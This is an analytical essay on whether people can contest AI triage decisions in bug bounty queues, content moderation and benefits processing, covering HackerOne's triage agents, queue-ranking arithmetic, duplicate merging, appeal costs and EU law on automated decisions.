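# Contestability of AI triage decisions in security and other queues short of human attention

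## What AI triage decides, and who can be harmed by it

Triage is the sorting of incoming items by urgency or merit when there are too many for staff to examine in full. Software companies triage reports of security flaws, social networks triage complaints about posts, and welfare agencies triage benefit claims. Organisations of all three kinds now use AI systems to rank items, merge similar ones, and close some that no member of staff has read.

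Any of these decisions can be wrong. Contestability is an affected party's practical ability to make the organisation review a decision and change it if it is wrong. An affected party is anyone who gains or loses by the decision. The problem is most acute in security, because the scarce resource is the attention of a few engineers, and since early 2026 AI has also been writing much of what they have to read.

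### One report, from submission to verdict

Suppose a researcher finds that a shop's website lets strangers read customers' orders. The shop runs a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for reports of security flaws (vulnerabilities). It uses HackerOne, a platform that receives these reports and, for a fee, sorts them. The researcher's report enters an inbox with the status "New".

According to HackerOne's *How Hai Triage Works*, an AI agent reviews each report within about 5 to 15 minutes. It estimates whether the report is valid and classifies the flaw by type, severity and the part of the system affected. If the report looks sound, the agent can send it straight to the validation team and post an automatic acknowledgement, which counts towards the platform's target time for a first response. If the agent has enough information and confidence, it can instead close the report or ask the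 researcher for more detail. Everything else goes to a human intake analyst, who sees the agent's assessment next to the report and either closes the report or passes it on.

An analyst who validates the report writes a summary with steps to reproduce the flaw. The analyst also proposes a payment and a severity based on the CVSS score, a number from 0 to 10 calculated from ratings of the flaw's properties. The shop's own team then confirms or changes the verdict.

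A report that fails gets one of four labels, and HackerOne's *Report States* lists how each changes the researcher's reputation score. "Informative" means that the information is valid but requires no action, and it doesn't change the score. "Not applicable" means that the report shows no valid, reproducible issue, and it subtracts five points. "Spam" subtracts ten. The effect of "duplicate" depends on the outcome of the original report. A resolved flaw adds seven points. A report that waits more than 30 days for information from the researcher closes automatically as informative. Since the agent can request that information, a researcher who misses the message could have a report closed without any person having read it.

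Some companies run their own AI on reports after the platform's AI has screened them. *Agents vs. agents*, from the search-software company Elastic, describes agents that take only the reports HackerOne's AI has marked for validation. One agent analyses each report in eight stages, and a second challenges the analysis. A report therefore passes through three AI judgements before a human engineer at Elastic makes the final decision.

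### The surge of 2026

Companies built these layers because writing a report came to take almost no effort, while checking one still took work. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) dates the change on HackerOne to February 2026. By the third quarter, report volume was the highest on record, 130% above a year earlier and 22% above the previous quarter.

*Needle problem?* (Ellis, 2026) gives Microsoft's figures second-hand, from a conference talk by Joe Miller about running the company's queue. According to this account, submissions had risen tenfold to around 10,000 a month. The share with "nothing to fix" had peaked at 42% and then fallen to 24%, and an engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported flaw did not exist. At an hour each, the reports with nothing to fix take about 2,400 hours a month, the working time of some 15 engineers. When Microsoft received a tenth as many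 reports, even the peak share of 42% would have meant only about 420 hours, so the load grew several times over even though the share fell from its peak.

Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, and a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. That comes to roughly 700 to 1,400 hours in six months, or the full-time work of about 0.7 to 1.3 engineers.

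Better reports do not necessarily reduce the work of reviewing them. Stenberg (2026), in *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, describes the experience of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, maintained by a small group of volunteers and staff. The project ended its bug bounty on February 1, 2026, after a run of fabricated reports. Reports then came back in large numbers and at much higher quality, and the good ones took longer to assess, from hours to days each. Stenberg also quotes an example from the firm Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of one business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour of an engineer's time per finding, reviewing them would cost $128,000.

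HackerOne's triage throughput in October was about 2.4 times that of a year before, but this does not show that human reading grew at the same pace. Throughput counts reports that leave the "New" state, whether a person or an agent moves them, and Lee puts the agents' share of total volume at close to 50%.

### When a low rank is a refusal

A ranking decision sets an item's place in a queue through a score, severity level or routing. While staff can clear the queue, a low rank is milder than a rejection because it delays review by only a few days. Once arrivals exceed capacity, a low-ranked item may never be reviewed.

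If a team receives 100 reports a day and can read 20, its backlog grows by 80 a day and reaches 2,400 after 30 days. If staff read reports in order of arrival, a new one must then wait 120 days. This delay is bad, but staff eventually read every report.

If an AI system scores the reports and staff start each day with the highest scores, they read the report in 10th place the same day. The report in 30th place has 29 ahead of it, and nine of those remain after staff clear 20. The next morning brings another 100 reports, of which about 29 score higher, so 38 are now ahead of it and 18 remain at the end of the day. After 30 days, about 270 remain ahead of it. Nobody has rejected this report, and its status may still be "New", but nobody will open it unless arrivals fall or the team grows.

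If *a* reports arrive each day, staff can read *c*, and a share *s* of arrivals scores higher than a given report, then the number ahead of that report changes by *as* − *c* per day. Staff reach the report only if *s* is smaller than *c*/*a*, which here is 20%. If arrivals grow by 130%, as they did at HackerOne, and the team does not, the cut-off drops to just under 9%. Staff would have reached a report outscored by 15% of arrivals before the surge, but they would not reach the same report after it.

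The harm this does depends on how good the scores are. If 20 of the 100 reports describe real flaws and the system puts all of them at the top, leaving the other 80 unread harms nobody. If it puts only 17 of them there, three real flaws a day go unread. Rules about age can help a particular report. GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, for instance, tells engineers to prioritise by severity and to take the oldest reports first. But moving an old report up displaces a newer one, and 80 a day go unread under any ordering.

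Two public sets of rules, neither about AI, make explicit that a severity rating can amount to a refusal to fix a flaw. In one of them, its guide for people who report flaws, Microsoft explains that a case it rates as low or moderate severity does not go forward to a fix. The case closes with the status "Complete", which here does not mean the flaw has been fixed.

The other example is the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and lists of affected products to CVE records, the public entries that give known vulnerabilities their identifiers. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST, the standards agency that runs the database, processed 45% more records in 2025 than in any earlier year but still could not keep up (NIST, 2026). Since April 15, 2026, it has labeled records outside its priority criteria "Lowest Priority - not scheduled for immediate enrichment".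 NIST concedes that the criteria may miss some high-impact flaws, and anyone can email to ask it to take up a particular record, as resources allow. Users of the database can at least see the label, while a researcher in 30th place in a scored queue usually gets no such notice.

### Two flaws under one number

Merging means judging that one item duplicates another, so that staff examine only one of them. Stenberg reports that duplicates at curl commonly come from people running the same scanner on the same code. Without merging, a team would read the same finding once for each of those people.

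HackerOne's *Agentic Duplicate Detection* describes how the software checks whether a new report duplicates an earlier one. It searches a program's past reports by keyword, similarity of meaning and technical details, then compares the type of flaw, target, method of attack and root cause. If the company resolved the earlier report some time ago, the software flags a possible regression (a repaired flaw that has come back) so that staff investigate before closing the new report.

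"The same flaw" can mean more than one thing. HackerOne gives the example of two SQL injections, attacks that slip database commands into an input, on one website. One is at an address that serves user records, and the other is at an address that serves orders. HackerOne counts them as separate flaws even if the same careless input checking caused both. Intigriti, another bug bounty platform, suggests asking whether the fix for the first report would also have fixed the second. That test is sensible, but the answer depends on how engineers choose to fix the flaw, and they may not have started when the reports are merged.

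Suppose the software treats the two injection reports as duplicates. Engineers repair the address that serves user records and mark the original report as resolved. The address that serves orders stays open to attack, and the only report that describes the problem is archived as a duplicate of a resolved one.

The second researcher is the person most likely to notice, but may have no access to the first report. HackerOne's *Duplicate Reports* leaves the choice to the company, which can add the researcher to the original report or give only its number. HackerOne's page on duplicate detection describes the reporter as able to view the original, but this is true only if the company shares it. Cantina, a platform that also runs security competitions, does not disclose the original at all, so a researcher who objects has to show how their finding differs from a report they cannot read. Rao explains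 in *My finding was marked Duplicate and I disagree* that the researcher should bring new proof, such as a different root cause or a technical write-up that the original lacked.

Microsoft's handling of duplicates does less damage when the match is wrong. Each duplicate keeps its own status in the portal, and Microsoft updates the reporter until it releases the fix, then thanks them publicly. A researcher who knows the release date can test whether the fix covers both flaws.

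### Closure without a reader

In an automatic closure, an AI system judges an item and closes it before any person has read it. HackerOne's agents do this with reports they classify as clear-cut. This is attractive when an empty report takes up an hour of skilled work.

Rejecting a good report does far more harm than accepting a bad one. Ellis, who helped build the queues at the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd, points out that accepting a bad report wastes an hour, while rejecting a good one means missing the flaw. It may also drive away the researcher, who learns that submitting reports is not worth the effort, and the next person to find the flaw may not report it. The people running the older queues therefore gave every plausible report the benefit of the doubt, which worked only while plausible but wrong reports were rare.

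A mistaken closure can also push the same researcher's later reports down the queue, even if they are unrelated. On HackerOne, a "not applicable" verdict lowers a researcher's "signal", a measure of the quality of their past reports, and Lee describes a system that routes new reports by this signal and severity.

### Who loses, and who finds out

When AI triage wrongly rejects a valid security report, the researcher who sent it stands to lose money, reputation and the time spent on the work. The software's users stand to lose more, because they keep running a vulnerable program. Good triage saves time for the maintainers who look after the code, but a wrong rejection hides a flaw they would have wanted to fix.

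Of these, only the researcher normally learns that there was a decision. HackerOne posts its agent's messages from an account with a "BOT" label, so the researcher can also tell that software sent them. A researcher whose report is closed gets a dated notice, but one whose report is ranked low gets no notice and cannot tell whether staff will reach it next or never. Users hear nothing in either case. There is a good reason for this, since announcing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, but it leaves the largest group of affected people unable to object. A maintainer who relies on a platform's filter may not know about a wrongly closed report either, unless someone reviews the closed ones.

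Content moderation has a similar structure. The poster can lose an audience or an account, and the person who reported the post can be left facing threats or abuse that no moderator looks at. Posters can see that a post has been removed, but may not be able to tell when the platform has made it less visible. Someone whose report is ranked low may get an acknowledgement and then hear nothing more.

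Triage in benefits processing mainly affects claimants, who can be harmed by either a low or a high rank. A claimant ranked low for payment waits without money, and one ranked high for fraud checks may come under suspicion and have a payment suspended. Claimants can expect to be told if a claim is refused, but if a score sends the claim to an investigator, they may see only an unexplained delay.

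### How contestability differs from explanation, recourse and oversight

Suppose the shop closes the report about customers' orders and explains that the address in question requires a login. If the researcher knows that it does not, the explanation is useful, but only if somebody has to read the reply. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines contestability by what a person knows, which must be enough to give them a basis for demanding that the decision-maker revoke the decision. In a crowded queue, this knowledge is necessary but not enough, because re-examination also takes the time of the staff whose shortage created the queue.

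Recourse is advice on how to get a better result next time, typically something like telling a rejected applicant that one more internship would have led to an interview. Huang and Grote write that recourse aims to change a future decision, while contestability aims to change a past one. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, add that recourse assumes the decision is correct, while a challenge starts from the possibility that it is wrong. Advice to "include a working demonstration in future" is recourse, and it does nothing to address the flaw described in a report that the shop has already closed.

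Freiesleben and colleagues also define two ways a decision can be wrong. For a security report, let *y* be 1 if the flaw is real and 0 if it is not. Nobody can observe *y* directly at intake, so the organisation's rule is to accept the report if the probability *p*(*x*) that the flaw is real, given the report's features *x*, exceeds a threshold *τ*. In practice it has only a model's estimate of that probability and a possibly mistaken record of the features. A decision is "normatively contestable" if it disagrees with *y*, and "epistemically contestable" if it disagrees with the decision that the true features and the true probability warrant.

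They then identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade an organisation, by its own standards, to reverse a decision. The record may contain a false value, such as the wrong version number. The model may never have considered evidence that overrules its answer, such as a working attack. Or other models with equally good support may give a different answer for the same case. They argue that common explanation methods do less, because showing that a model errs somewhere near the case in question is weak ground for overturning the decision itself.

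These definitions fit closures better than ranks because they assume a fixed threshold. In the queue of 100 reports, the effective threshold is the score of the 20th report that day. A researcher whose report ranks 30th may find no error in how it was handled, yet it still misses the threshold. To show that the rank was wrong, the researcher would have to compare the report with others that only the company can see.

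Oversight is the job of the organisation's own staff. *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a 2026 taxonomy of human involvement in AI systems, defines a human overseer as someone who can intervene without taking part in every individual decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) criticises research on oversight for usually focusing on the professional who operates the system and neglecting the person subject to the result. Staff can oversee a system without that person being able to contest its decisions, and the reverse is also possible. At Elastic, an engineer rules on every report that reaches the company's agents, but that alone gives a researcher no way to have the ruling reconsidered. On HackerOne, a report can be closed before any person has read it, but if the researcher comments, the report goes to a person.

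## The argument over who should be able to challenge a triage decision

The economic case for appeals is that people who lose a decision often know more about what went wrong than anyone who might check it. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that courts let the losing side start an appeal in order to use this knowledge. Because the higher court hears only some cases, appeals can reduce mistakes more cheaply than making every trial more careful. The same reasoning applies to triage, where a fast but fallible AI system can make the first decisions and people can review the ones somebody disputes.

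An appeal is evidence of a mistake only if people appeal wrong decisions more often than right ones. A researcher who has just read a stranger's order on a shop's website knows that the flaw is real. Someone who has forwarded a scanner's output may not know whether the flaw is real, and an appeal from that person gives the company almost no information.

Fair treatment is a separate reason to allow appeals. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) defines legitimacy as a widespread belief among people subject to a power that its holders exercise it rightfully. Abiri draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's finding that people more readily accept even unfavourable decisions from an authority that hears them, treats them with respect and gives reasons. On this view, a welfare agency owes a claimant "a credible second look" even if the first decision was correct. This reason is stronger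 for someone whose rent depends on the claim than for someone who submitted forty security scanner findings in an afternoon.

Appeals may also make the first decision better. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) models a decision as a number *d*, with a correct value *d\** and a cost *c* of appealing. The losing side appeals only if it stands to gain more than *c*, so it won't appeal a decision between *d\** − *c* and *d\** + *c*. An adjudicator who can predict this stays within that range. In the simplest version of the model, the possibility of an appeal is enough to keep decisions there, so nobody ever appeals. Lowering *c* narrows the range. An AI agent has no career to protect, so in triage the threat of appeal has to influence the company that sets the agent's thresholds.

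That company could also become more careless. In the model in *Biased Judgments without Biased Judges* (Hübert 2019), unbiased judges can put less effort into getting cases right because the losing side can appeal. If a judge is averse enough to being reversed, judgments also favour the side with more resources. A company might likewise close reports more aggressively because it expects appeals to catch its mistakes, leaving researchers to do its quality control unpaid.

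Definitions of contestability differ in what they let people challenge. Huang and Grote's definition covers only unfavourable decisions about an individual, not whether the organisation should use the model at all. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) surveys wider definitions, some of which let people dispute design choices before a system makes any decisions. It also reports four questions that any policy on challenges has to settle: what people can contest, who can contest it, who is accountable, and what kind of review follows.

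In the shop's case, it isn't obvious who should answer a challenge. HackerOne's agent may have closed the report, but the shop owns the website. The shop's customers also have a stake in the decision, but they never hear of it. A statute may settle some of these questions, and good records help, but *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that a record creates neither a right to contest a decision nor a procedure for contesting it.

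### Enough to reopen a case, and enough to reverse it

Huang and Grote distinguish two standards of evidence. Evidence meets the "triggering standard" if it is enough to start a review, and the "overturn standard" if it is enough to change the decision. They base their definition on the triggering standard, which requires a serious possibility of error.

Suppose the shop claims that the address requires a login, and the researcher replies with a screenshot of a stranger's order in a browser that is not logged in. The screenshot could be fake, so it shouldn't be enough to reverse the decision, but it is a good reason to look again. If an engineer repeats the steps and sees the order, that is enough to reverse it.

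A single standard for both reopening a case and reversing a decision would work badly. If the shop demanded proof before it looked, researchers would fail whenever the proof was in the shop's own server records. If a plausible story were enough to reverse a closure, anyone with a language model could get one reversed. Separate standards also help with a disagreement over the burden of proof. Huang and Grote assume that the affected person has to detect the error, while *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* places the burden on the operator to show that the decision was fair and followed the rules. The researcher could be required to justify reopening the case, and the company could then be required to defend its decision.

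The triggering standard is right for admitting appeals to a crowded queue, but "serious possibility" has to be defined as a number, which depends on what else staff could be reading. In the queue of 100 reports a day, where staff read 20, an appeal takes the place of the report ranked 20th. If that report has a 25% chance of describing a real flaw, an appeal with a 5% chance should wait, and one with a 60% chance should go ahead (assuming the flaws would be equally serious). When more reports arrive, the one ranked 20th is more likely to describe a real flaw, so evidence that would have reopened a case in a quiet month no longer does. A company can avoid this problem by setting aside reading time for appeals alone.

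Some triggers for a review don't depend on an appeal. One is disagreement between equally well-supported models, which Freiesleben and colleagues count among the grounds for reversing a decision. They prove that the share of models in the minority is a lower bound on the probability of error, provided that the facts on record are correct. If seven of ten such models reject a report and three accept it, for example, at least three are wrong about what the evidence warrants, whichever side is right. Since the seven may well be right, such disagreement looks better suited to starting a review than to reversing the decision. A company could run the comparison every time it closes a report.

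One objection to any evidence threshold is that AI can write evidence too. This is a serious problem for screenshots and technical narratives, but less so for a demonstration that staff can run on a test copy of the software, because they can check whether it works. Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025) argue in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* that computer-aided arbitration would need a strict list of the arguments and evidence it accepts, and that people should be able to contest the list itself. The ability to contest the list matters in security because some real flaws are dangerous or impractical to demonstrate, and a rule that accepts only working attacks would exclude them.

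### Moving up a queue moves others down

The argument so far fits closures best, because whether a flaw is real doesn't depend on what anyone else has reported, whereas the rank a report deserves in the queue does.

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, work out who loses when someone else is given higher priority. They study public services such as housing for homeless people, but their model applies directly to security reports. Suppose that 12 of the day's 100 reports are rated critical, 30 high and 58 lower, and that staff read 20. They read all 12 critical reports and pick eight of the 30 high ones at random, so each high report has a 27% chance of being read. If one researcher appeals and gets a report moved from high to critical, staff will certainly read it, but they can then read only seven of the other 29 high reports, whose chance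 falls to 24%.

The successful appeal raises one report's chance of human review by 73 percentage points and lowers the chances of 29 others at the cut-off by 2.5 points each, which adds up to the same amount. The 12 reports already rated critical lose nothing, and the 58 lower ones had no chance to begin with. The people who submitted the 29 reports took no part in the appeal and will not hear about it.

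Some claims to a higher place in the queue are still easy to judge. If the severity score assumes that an attacker needs an account, and no account is needed, the company can correct the score without looking at any other report. The correction moves down only those reports that were ahead because of the mistake.

Claims of unequal treatment are harder. Dignum and colleagues list similarity as a possible ground for a challenge, meaning that the system approved someone with the same properties. A loan applicant might hear of such a case from a neighbour, but a security researcher can't see comparable reports because they describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet, and showing them to a stranger could help an attacker. Benefit files are private for other reasons. The researcher could instead supply facts only about their own report, while a member of staff compares it with a few reports on either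 side of the cut-off. The researcher would then have to trust that comparison or an outside auditor who samples such comparisons.

Advice on writing better reports is subject to the same arithmetic. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, studies what happens when an organisation with fixed capacity tells many rejected people how to reach the passing score. Suppose ten researchers improve their reports to match exactly the score that earned the 20th and last reading yesterday, while the other scores stay the same. Nineteen reports are still ahead of them, so 11 tie for the one remaining reading. Ten of the 11 will go unread, although every improved report met the target.

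Jabbari's algorithm predicts how far the threshold will move, then chooses whom to advise and what score they should aim for. In tests on four real and two synthetic datasets, this made the advice significantly more likely to work than advice based on the old threshold. In a security queue, the threshold could move a lot, because people can use a language model to polish their reports with almost no effort. The threshold would then rise because reports were better presented, and a researcher who described a real flaw in plain prose could fall below it.

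### What a successful challenge should change

The simplest remedy is to review the item again. TSPA's *User Appeals*, a guide for content moderation workers, describes a trade-off between repeating the original review process and giving the reviewer something new, such as context from the user. Repeating the process gives consistent results, but it is likely to repeat any mistake the process caused. Putting the same report through the same model is an extreme case of this. A useful second review of an automatic closure needs a human reader, a working demonstration, or at least the researcher's answer to the reason for closing it.

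For a report that nobody has opened, the natural remedy is a guaranteed maximum wait. Abiri asks for short, published time limits and a rule that silence doesn't count as a denial. But no company can guarantee everyone a maximum wait while it is short of readers. It could instead keep four of its 20 daily readings for appeals, and it would meet its deadline for them as long as no more than four a day qualified. The reports in 17th to 20th place would lose their readings. Moon and Guha analyse a similar scheme, which gives each category a fixed share of the capacity. As long as the shares stay fixed and nobody reallocates unused capacity, growth in one category can't reduce anyone's chances in another, so a surge in new reports could not crowd out appeals, or the reverse.

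When two reports are merged by mistake, the item should be split so that the second flaw gets its own status and repair. Settling this takes less judgement than settling a dispute over rank, because testing the repaired software shows whether the first repair also stopped the second attack. But the test has to wait for the first repair, and users remain exposed until then. Staff can avoid the delay by comparing the reports at the start, though they then have to read both.

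None of these remedies fully repairs the harm from a wrong verdict. A reversal on HackerOne should also restore the reputation points the researcher lost. The same fault may have led to other reports being wrongly closed, so Abiri wants remedies to correct rules as well as outcomes, with a public register of appeals, their results and the rule changes that followed. For a triage system, correcting a rule should include applying the corrected version to past closures, so that researchers who never appealed also benefit.

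### Do security reporters still have a special claim?

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) describes outsiders' feedback on open-source projects as a gift that maintainers are free to ignore. As head of the security team for the programming language Go, Valsorda taught new members that vulnerability reports were the exception, because the reporter offered a scarce insight and kept it confidential until the project could ship a fix. In return, the project owed the reporter a prompt response and public credit.

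Valsorda now thinks that both things a reporter offers, a finding and secrecy about it, are less valuable than they were. Language models are as good as almost any security researcher, and maintainers can run them. Attackers can run them too, so secrecy is less useful. (Valsorda concedes in a footnote that not everyone could yet use the best models, but expects open models to catch up in one to three months.) The hard part is working out which findings are real, and strangers can't help much with that. Sorting through an inbox of reports is about as productive as sorting through a model's output. Valsorda makes an exception for reporters whom the maintainers already trust.

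Ellis argues that anyone who finds a vulnerability has found a risk that needs reporting, and that turning that person away because staff are overloaded "fixes the wrong part". Ellis accepts limits on submissions as a way to buy time, but sees education and better tools for researchers as the lasting answer to poor reports. Ellis's comparison of a wasted hour with a missed flaw supports the same view.

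Both arguments rest on the safety of users, but they differ on how many of the reported flaws the maintainers would have found and fixed anyway. The duplicate reports at curl, many from people running the same scanner on the same code, support Valsorda's argument. Contrast Security's scan, which produced 3,560 findings, supports the opposing one. A maintainer who runs such a scan and reads a tenth of the output has not found the flaws in the rest, so an outsider who confirms one of them has done work that still needed doing. Valsorda's argument is strongest for public code, which anyone can scan. It is weaker for a company that pays a platform to handle reports because it has no security staff of its own.

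If attackers have the same tools, an unrepaired flaw may also be more dangerous than it used to be. Valsorda replies that attackers probably face the same bottleneck in sorting real findings from false ones. That reduces the danger, but an attacker can stop at the first finding that works, while maintainers have to deal with all of them.

Valsorda is uneasy about the conclusion. A few days before writing the essay, Valsorda argued that curl went too far in suspending its reporting channels for a month, because dropping a security report "feels viscerally wrong". Valsorda still feels this way, but admits to having no argument that answering reports is the best use of a maintainer's time.

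A reporter may still have a claim even if Valsorda is right about the flaws. Suppose the shop wrongly closes a report and its own scan finds the same flaw the next week. The customers have lost little, but the researcher has lost a payment and five points. The shop invited the work and offered money for it, so it owes the researcher a fair decision. Volunteers who never offered a bounty made no such promise, so the only case for hearing an appeal there is the benefit to users.

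### What appeals cost

Suppose an AI system closes 1,000 reports and gets 30 of them wrong. Researchers appeal 60% of the wrong closures, which is 18, and 10% of the 970 correct ones, which is 97. At 30 minutes each, staff need 57.5 hours to read the 115 appeals, about a third of one engineer's month, and they recover 18 real flaws. If they had reviewed 115 closures at random, they would have found three or four.

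Now suppose an AI agent drafts an appeal as soon as a closure arrives, so that appealing takes no effort and researchers contest half of the correct closures. Staff would spend 251.5 hours reading 503 appeals and would recover the same 18 flaws.

| What staff read | Closures read | Hours | Errors found | Hours per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals, including 10% of correct closures | 115 | 57.5 | 18 | 3.2 |
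| Random sample of the same size | 115 | 57.5 | 3.5 | 16.7 |
| Appeals, including 50% of correct closures | 503 | 251.5 | 18 | 14.0 |
| Random sample of the same size | 503 | 251.5 | 15.1 | 16.7 |
| Every closure | 1,000 | 500 | 30 | 16.7 |

Suppose a share *e* of closures are wrong, and researchers appeal a share *w* of the wrong closures and *r* of the right ones. Reviewing an appeal is then *w* / (*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*) times as likely to expose an error as reviewing a random closure. This ratio is 5.2 in the first case and 1.2 in the second. It is 1 when *w* and *r* are equal, which means the researchers' knowledge doesn't help find errors.

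These figures hold only if a second reading always gets the right answer. If reviewers caught 80% of the errors and wrongly reopened 5% of the correct closures, then with 115 appeals they would reopen about 14 real flaws and five correctly closed reports. With 503 appeals, they would still reopen about 14 real flaws, but also 24 correctly closed reports.

On these numbers, Ellis's point holds even during the flood. Fourteen hours is not long to spend finding a flaw that exposes customers' orders. But the team needs 251.5 hours, about a month's work for one and a half engineers, and may not have them. Valsorda's argument also raises the time spent per extra flaw found. If the maintainers' own scans would soon have caught 80% of the wrongly closed flaws, the first batch of appeals catches only 3.6 that they would otherwise have missed, at 16 hours each.

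Shavell points out that people deciding whether to appeal weigh the benefits to themselves against their own burden, and ignore the burden on everyone else. When people do appeal, the process can therefore use more resources than it is worth. AI widens the gap between the two burdens because an appeal now takes almost no effort to write but still takes a person half an hour to read. Letting reviewers refuse appeals can save some of this time, but Shavell notes that it also weakens the threat of appeal that kept the first decision-maker honest.

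An evidence threshold does better if staff can check for the evidence quickly. Suppose they spend three minutes checking each of the 503 appeals for a working demonstration, and that 16 of the 18 good appeals and a tenth of the 485 bad ones pass. The checks take 25 hours, and fully reviewing the 64 or so appeals that pass takes another 32. The total is about the same as before the flood of appeals, and staff recover 16 flaws. They miss the other two because the researchers who reported them had no working demonstration.

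Filing limits are cruder. A limit of one open appeal per researcher restrains someone with forty scanner findings, but it also holds back a skilled researcher with three wrongly closed reports. Letting researchers file again as soon as an appeal succeeds would reduce this problem. A determined spammer can still get around the limit by opening more accounts. Ellis's objection to limits on reports is weaker against limits on appeals, because the company has already received the report.

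Gaming is harder to rule out, because the more a company explains its decisions, the easier it is to write reports that suit the model. Huang and Grote add that such manipulation is easier for people who are already well placed. They also say that repeated queries could let someone reconstruct the model or extract private data, which is a reason to limit how often people may test altered inputs. A company can still state the fact it relied on ("this address requires a login") without describing how the model weighs it, and that fact is usually what a researcher who has found a real flaw needs.

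### Appeals or audits

Some scholars of content moderation think that effort should go somewhere other than individual appeals. Douek (2022) argues in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* that correcting errors one at a time can't govern such a large and changeable system, and that regulation should target the decisions made before any single case arises. Rachel Griffin and Erik Stallman propose a practical version in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA's Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), in which well-paid experts would review representative samples and use the results to improve the system. They expect that giving overworked moderators more complaints would lead to more rubber-stamping, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

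Griffin and Stallman's argument from scale is weaker than it looks, because the workload depends on how many people appeal as well as on the number of removals. They cite three months in which YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments. If each appeal took a minute, handling the comment appeals would take about 40 full-time reviewers if users appealed one removal in a thousand, and about 4,000 if they appealed one in ten. Griffin and Stallman also make an exception for the most serious decisions, and would generally let someone who loses a whole account appeal to a person.

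Audits have advantages over appeals. In the worked example, researchers never appealed 12 of the 30 wrong closures, and only another kind of check would find those. Appeals also correct errors in only one direction. Shavell shows that when only one side can appeal, decisions that wrongly favour that side go unchallenged. No researcher will complain that a company accepted an empty report or rated a trivial flaw as critical, so a company that adjusted its system only in response to appeals would drift towards accepting too much. Appeals are also a poor measure of how often the system is wrong. Staff would reverse 18 of the 115 appealed decisions, or 16%, when the true error rate was 3%.

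A random sample does estimate that rate, but a small one estimates it imprecisely. Finding three errors in a sample of 115 closures would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 7%.

Appeals can, however, be better than a random sample of the same size for finding a systemic fault. Suppose 12 of the 30 errors have one cause, such as a model that misreads reports about a particular file format. At the same 60% rate, about seven of the 12 would be appealed, enough for somebody to notice the pattern. A random sample of 115 would contain one or two of them. But people can't appeal a decision they don't know about, such as a low rank, so for ranking decisions a company has to sample the unread part of its own queue.

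An audit also does nothing for most of the people whose cases fall outside the sample. Huang and Grote make this complaint about purely systemic approaches, which leave out individual agency. A claimant whose payment has stopped because of a wrong record gains little from learning that the system is right 97% of the time. In security, users bear part of the loss, and a corrected rule may protect them as well as a successful appeal would, provided the company applies it to the reports it has already closed.

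A company can both review appeals and check closures at random, and the order affects how long each error takes to find. Once staff have dealt with the 115 appeals, 885 closures remain, of which 12 are wrong. Checking these at random would take about 37 hours for each error found, more than ten times as long as finding one through the first batch of appeals.

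## What the law gives people who want to challenge an automated decision

A company can choose whether to hear appeals unless a law or contract requires it to. Most laws on automated decisions protect the person a decision is about, such as someone refused a loan or a benefit by a computer. These laws suit a security researcher less well than a benefits claimant, because the verdict on the researcher's report is about a flaw in software. They also leave out the people who use that software.

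### When a score is itself a decision

The best-known right is in Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It lets people refuse to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right applies only if there is a decision about an individual, the decision is solely automated, and its effect is serious enough (Verfassungsblog, 2023). An organisation may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented.

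Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards. The organisation must also disclose that it makes such decisions and give "meaningful information about the logic involved". It normally has a month to respond to a request. But Article 22 doesn't specify what the human reviewer must examine, and it doesn't suspend the decision while the challenge is pending. If the challenge fails or goes unanswered, the person can complain to a data protection authority or go to court.

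The conditions leave a gap when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held and for the removal of entries that were allegedly wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that only its customers made decisions. The German court that referred the case saw that, if SCHUFA was right, OQ could not get an explanation from either company, because the lender lacked the information and SCHUFA, which had it, was not the decision-maker.

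The CJEU held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the third party "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Michalsons quotes the ruling. The court relied on the finding that a poor score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", which Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* highlights. The court then sent the case back to Germany for a ruling on whether national law validly authorised such scoring.

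Security triage often divides the work in the same way. HackerOne's agent assesses a report, and the shop's team confirms or changes the verdict. If the team follows nearly every assessment, the reasoning in SCHUFA suggests that the assessment is the real decision, even though a person gives the final approval. To argue this, a researcher would need evidence of how often staff depart from the AI's advice, but researchers can't normally see those figures. The court also didn't set a percentage for how often staff must follow the advice.

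In February 2025, in a case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a bare formula is not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person can see. The court added that it may be enough to show how changes to the personal data would have affected the result. This could help someone spot a false entry, but it doesn't show that the decision was wrong.

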